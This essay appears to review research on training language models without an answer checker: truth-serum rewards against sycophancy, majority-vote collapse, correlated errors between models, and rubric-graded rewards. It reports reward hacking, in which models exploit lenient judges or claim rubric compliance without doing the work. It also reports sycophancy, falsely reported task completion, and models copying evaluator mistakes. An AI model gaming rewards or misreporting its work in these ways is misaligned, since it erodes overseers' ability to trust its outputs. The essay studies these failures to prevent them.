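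Two judges who always say "correct" earn nothing, because d, b and c are all zero. If they agree on everything and use each label five times in each batch of ten, they earn 25 × 25 = 625. If one of them reverses every label, both factors become −25 and the product is still 625, so a pair in which one judge always says the opposite of what it believes earns as much as an honest pair.

The method adjusts how strongly each judge favors each label without retraining the underlying models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that it improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on three sets of exam questions. They keep each judge close to a starting policy that they assume is truthful, which makes reversal unlikely. But the writer is rewarded for matching the majority label, so an error that most judges share goes uncorrected.

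The Bayesian truth serum can also serve as a reward. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question from one small model. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how common each answer would be overall. After training, the model changed its answer under user pressure on 4% of test questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly worked about as well. On the same questions, three of the five models they tried changed little.

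They also compared reward rules and found that stronger theoretical guarantees didn't predict better results. A version of the truth serum that makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups didn't significantly reduce sycophancy, while a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the reduction comes from giving rarer answers a larger reward, which leaves less to gain from going along with the user.

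Two of their runs ended with the model giving the same answer to every question. Once all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement, they all score zero, so GRPO stops changing the model. Human groups face this risk much less. An equilibrium is stable against one person changing her answer alone, but a training update changes every copy of a model at once, so the copies can drift together into an uninformative agreement that strangers would find hard to coordinate.

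### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler reward treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the model more certain of whatever it already tended to say. In the paper's formula, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has a 40% share and the right one has 30%. After three full updates, the wrong answer has 93% and the right one about 3.5%. Real updates are smaller, but they move the shares in the same direction as long as the majority answer doesn't change.

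When researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, rewarding the model's majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding the true answer. Later the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the model's own confidence also failed. One such reward led to very short answers, and others led to repetition. Training the model on one problem at a time with a confidence reward changed whether its main answer was right on only 3 of 25 problems.

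Wrong majority answers seem to cause the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training became stable when the researchers left those answers out of the reward, although finding them requires an answer key. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why the errors build up across questions. Every question reinforces a change that pushes all answers the same way, such as toward a favorite number, while a change specific to one question is reinforced only by that question. Removing the shared push prevented the collapse. The collapse was also worse with larger training sets, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small ones are safer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) mathematically derives a similar collapse, in which the model gives the same answer to every question, and proposes updating only the model's reasoning, not its final answer.

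Majority voting can still be useful when its errors are unrelated. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that whether votes can replace a verifier depends on whether their errors share a component across a batch of questions. Errors in policy forecasts could easily share one, for example if a model overestimates the benefits of every government program. Preventing collapse would keep such a model from giving the same answer to every question, but its forecasts would still be too optimistic.

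### Agreement among models is weak evidence

Models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers across many models, and more between accurate ones, so better models may be less useful for checking each other's answers.

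Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If each pair in a group of n forecasters has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At an error correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million to only 1.3. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and some shared error is unavoidable, since even perfect forecasters all err in the same direction when an event with a 90% chance doesn't happen.

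In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) spent 25 times as much computing on polling models and found no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that consensus among independently trained models can select better answers than a model trained to score each step of reasoning. That advantage depends on the models making different errors, so a developer will probably gain less from polling copies of one model.

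Discussion may make agreement even less informative. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave groups of models the starting answers of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In two matched comparisons, the models reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did, and their agreement didn't track accuracy.

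A developer can instead check whether one model's forecasts fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency partly by how much a trader could earn from it. If a model gives a 30% chance that the allowance will cut child poverty by a tenth and a 60% chance that it won't, a trader could buy both bets for 90 cents and be certain to collect $1. The developer can catch this mistake without waiting fifty years. But a model that answered 50% to both would pass, and copies of a model that share an error can all be consistent.

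Model peers have some advantages over people. Copies of one model come close to having a common prior, which the truth serum requires and human groups rarely have. They are also quick to question. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring two models on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor.

A developer can also control what each copy reads. One copy could see only Canadian studies of child allowances and another only British ones, so that their agreement would rest on partly separate evidence, although both would tend to interpret it in the same way. The developer could then remove a study and ask again, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because they can't forget a study they have read. The developer could also check whether longer answers receive higher rewards regardless of content.

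### Whether honesty carries over to unresolvable questions

None of these training experiments measured the quality of a model's answers to unresolvable questions. The researchers left the answer keys out of the reward but used them to measure accuracy. Mytsyk and colleagues came closest by testing a model on debate topics with no correct answer, but that test measured only whether the model kept its original position when a user disagreed. A developer who used these methods for the allowance would be relying on honesty learned from exam questions to carry over to unresolvable ones.

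The impossibility result by Friedl and colleagues concerns this step. Their code-labeling example showed that even flawless rewards in training can produce either an honest model or one that copies the evaluator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that maximizes its reward under all conditions will copy the evaluator, mistakes included.

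Friedl and colleagues assume that training favors neither kind of model, that rewards depend only on the model's behavior and on facts the developers can observe, and that the model and the developers represent the world using the same variables. An honest answer in this setting is a single best guess, so the result doesn't directly cover answers given as probabilities.

A more general version of the result applies whenever two different goals would earn the same reward in training. That could happen with peer prediction, where a model that reports its own judgment on exam questions may earn as much as one that says whatever best predicts its peers' answers. The two models would answer differently about the allowance if their peers shared a mistake that both models could recognize.

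This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' theorems, which show that honesty benefits a model while the reward rule is in force. A finished model gets no reward for answering a user's question about the allowance honestly, so its answer depends on which habit it learned in training. Friedl and colleagues compare this with an auction, which can reveal what a painting is worth to a bidder only because the winner really gets the painting.

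The result leaves several ways to make honesty more likely. Training might favor honest models for reasons unrelated to the reward, perhaps because reporting a judgment is simpler than predicting an evaluator. Evaluators' mistakes won't necessarily teach dishonesty if they are too random for a model to predict. Developers can also learn to observe more, as astronomers did when they used a telescope to identify Neptune, whose position they had inferred from the orbit of Uranus. But developers can't observe what happens in 2076 in time to train a model now.

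The remaining option is to base rewards partly on a model's internal activity, which the theorem about behavior doesn't cover. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe suggests this could work, because it still found a difference between true and false claims inside models that had stopped reporting it. But they fitted the probe on puzzles with known answers, so a developer would need other evidence that it could recognize an honest forecast about the allowance.

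## Rubrics and learned judges in place of a checker

A developer can also reward an essay about the child allowance by listing what a good essay should contain and having a language model check each item. This list, called a rubric, serves the same purpose as a program's tests, except that the model has to judge whether an essay "explains the main risks" instead of just running a test.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

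In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model this way on about 20,000 medical questions, and another on a similar number of science questions. The method works as follows:

1. A stronger language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric, usually with seven or eight items.
2. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These are worth 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 points.
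3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides which items each answer satisfies. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available.
5. GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 units but recommends only about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommended all 780 could still earn 1.7 of the 5.3 available points (32%), with 1 point for using the right formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data. Partial credit helps when no answer is fully right, but here it would reward dangerous advice.

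In a variant that worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score. The researchers tested this variant on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
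| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement, and the best rubric adds about four points. A rubric written without a reference answer did barely better than simply comparing the response with a reference answer. That is discouraging for the child allowance question, since nobody has a reliable reference answer about the allowance's effects in fifty years. The test also favored rubric training, because it used rubrics and the same model graded both the training and the test. But the science model also improved on multiple-choice questions, where a judge's taste has little influence, by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's overall impression.

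In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured how much improvement is lost when a checklist graded by a model replaces a true checker in training. They used instructions that a program can verify, such as "write exactly three bullet points", but trained with the checklist instead of the program. Their model's score on a test of such instructions rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the program raised it to 88.9%, so the checklist achieved about three quarters of that gain. A weaker judge did 3.4 points better when it graded separate items than when it gave one verdict, while a stronger judge did slightly better with one verdict.

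The judge also has to stay independent of the model it grades. When Dash and colleagues let the model grade itself without safeguards, the model came to approve nearly everything and its score fell to 55.1%. They caution that checklists depend on splitting a task into separate pass-or-fail requirements, which may not be possible for more subjective work.

### Borrowing an answer key

Another approach turns an open question into multiple choice. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed a model two answers to a request and rewarded it for picking the one marked as better in an existing data set. This raised a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average on seven open-ended tests from 32.7 to 40.8, compared with 37.5 for training with a reward model. A model that hadn't learned to reason at length gained only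 half a point over reward-model training. Training only on multiple choice also made the models' written answers very short, so the researchers mixed in a little reward-model training.

*RLPR* (2025) uses a method that needs no judge. After the model has reasoned about a question, the method takes the probability the model assigns to each word of a reference answer and uses the average as the reward. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods on answers of about ten words.

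For longer answers, Jiang and colleagues extract keywords from reference answers and reward a model for using them in the same order, with extra credit for matching the references' length and format. On five open-ended tests, a small Qwen model trained this way averaged 31.1. The same model averaged 28.8 when trained with a reward model, 28.3 with a rubric and 27.5 with the probability method. Training it to imitate the same number of reference answers gave 26.7, so much of the gain came from having good examples.

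All these methods need someone to supply or choose a good answer first. For the allowance's long-run effects, that answer would be an expert's opinion, and the reward would measure how closely the model's answer resembled it. Keywords might not capture that opinion, because an essay that says the allowance will raise birth rates could contain the same keywords as one that says it won't.

### A memo that meets every criterion

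Suppose a developer trains a model to write policy memos on the child allowance and scores them with this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites at least five studies | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Covers cost, poverty, jobs and birth rates | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| States the main uncertainties | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Memo A examines the three most relevant studies closely and recommends an allowance the country can afford to keep paying. Memo B gives one line to each of eight studies, then recommends paying for the allowance by ending free school meals for the same children. Every item in the rubric is reasonable, but training on it would make memos like B more common.

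This rubric gives 2 points for making a recommendation, so unlike a reward for the share of supported claims, it doesn't encourage the model to leave out its judgment. But the model gets the same 2 points whether its advice is wise or foolish, just as an unchecked claim gets the same default reward whether it is true or false.

The developer could add the criterion "the advice is wise", worth w points. Suppose the judge is right about this 60% of the time. Memo A's expected score is then 5 + 0.6w and memo B's is 10 + 0.4w, so A scores higher on average only if w is more than 25. The new criterion would make up over 71% of the rubric, and the reward would depend mostly on an unreliable opinion. If the judge were right 90% of the time, any w above 6.25 would be enough.

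A rubric therefore brings the allowance question back into training, but the bias can shift from which questions are included to what the answers contain, favoring whatever somebody could list and a judge could recognize. A judge asked for a single overall score can take wisdom into account, but only if it can tell wise advice from foolish advice.

### Models that exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found something close to memo B in real training. They trained small models on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check whether the answers really met the criteria the judge had newly credited.

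With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for something the answer only implied. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the leading models rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and the rate didn't rise over time.

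Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. The three leading models compared answers from the medical model trained under the stronger judge with answers from the original model. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

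About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics didn't change the HealthBench score, perhaps because the model that wrote the rubrics was poor at predicting mistakes.

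The evidence is limited because models, not doctors, made all the comparisons, and each setting had only one training run. No run used a different balance of criteria, so the results don't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder form of exploitation, in which a model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. After 600 rounds, all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores on those prompts no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones.

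Researchers are working on defenses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. These methods could make it harder to score well with a bad memo, but the developer still needs a judge that can tell whether a memo is good.

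### When human approval is a poor guide

People could replace the model as judge, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this fails on some fuzzy tasks. People can judge other fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one. They are also fairly reliable judges of writing, so their ratings can train a model to write well.

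Human judgment becomes a problem when it is wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Asking more judges doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake, and the same is true of models that share an error.

Training on approval can then make errors harder to find. Reviewers don't reward the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. For example, when writing a test of another model's honesty, it might choose a file name that lets that model recognize the test. AI may also produce more work than people can review carefully, or arguments they can't follow.

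They worry most about AI that does research on making future AI systems safe. Scientists can often recover from bad judgment because later experiments expose the error, and a government can revise a child allowance that isn't working. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe might not be able to correct the mistake. The argument holds even if the AI doesn't deliberately deceive anyone.

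The claim that errors will become harder to catch is a prediction. Among current failures, Bowkis and colleagues cite GPT-5.5's false reports of having finished impossible coding tasks, which occurred in 29% of attempts. They acknowledge that many such errors are relatively easy to spot.

### Easier tasks or better oversight

One option is to train a model on easier tasks and rely on the skill generalizing to harder ones. For example, a model could practice predicting the results of existing honesty tests, since a developer can look those results up. The developer would hope that this makes the model good at designing new experiments to find out whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model only learns to predict the results of bad tests. And a developer who can't judge the new experiments can't tell whether the skill has carried over.

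Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on more checkable tasks will make models good at tasks people judge badly. Models' good writing is weak evidence that skill spreads this way, because people can reward good writing directly. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat with a reward model improved chat far more than training on mathematics did, which supports the distinction between rewarding a skill directly and relying on transfer from checkable tasks.

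The alternative is to improve the judging, for example by splitting a hard question into parts that people can assess. In a method called debate, two models argue and a person may need to judge only the point that decides the argument. Some parts will still need judgment, such as how far the results of Canada's child allowance apply to another country. Splitting the question helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

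Someone also has to combine the parts into an overall judgment. If ten independent studies each double the odds that the allowance works, together they raise the probability from 50% to 99.9%. If all ten analyzed the same survey in the same way, they count as one study and raise it to only 67%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to handle evidence that overlaps to an unknown degree. A rubric that adds up points has the same weakness, because it can reward one strength several times under different names.

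### How well models judge research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, little better than chance.

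The final test used 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had felt strongly confident after a discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

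Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all nineteen models tested had guessed independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance of at least one scoring that high. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it put little effort into reasoning, which suggests that its reasoning helped. The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both are among the best on general tests of AI agents.

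Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that, on same-question pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Like the rubric that ranked memo B higher, the models gave more weight to a quality that is easy to see than to whether the project was worth doing.

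A model could also agree with the researchers every time and share all their mistakes. *TastyBench* avoids relying on their opinions by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations. Leading models did badly at this too, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research. *SoundnessBench*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), is much larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels come from reviewers' opinions of whether the work was sound.

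### Recognizing a good idea

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes empirical research, which relies on experiments, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument and is harder to evaluate. The opposing view in the debate over the essay is that people can recognize enough conceptual progress when someone presents it, even if they couldn't have made it themselves. This is often true. For example, few people would notice on their own why a pair of conditional forecasts can't measure the effect of a mask mandate, but most can follow the explanation.

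The low agreement in *TASTE* doesn't refute this view, because a proposal gives a reader less to check than a finished argument. But judges also have to reject bad arguments that look good. Suppose a model produces 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are sound, and judges accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. They will accept 45 sound arguments and 190 unsound ones, so 19% of the arguments they accept will be sound. If training on their approval makes the unsound arguments persuasive enough that judges accept 40% of them, that share drops to 11%.

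Carlsmith suggests not relying on recognition alone. Developers could automate empirical research first, since people can test its results, and use it to study how well skill and honesty carry over from tasks people can evaluate to tasks they can't.

Such a study still needs hard questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions whose answers experts can judge easily but other people can't, or finished research projects whose results the model hasn't seen. A developer could have non-experts reward the model's answers and experts grade them. If the non-experts' approval rose during training but the experts' grades did not, the model would have learned to persuade without becoming more accurate.
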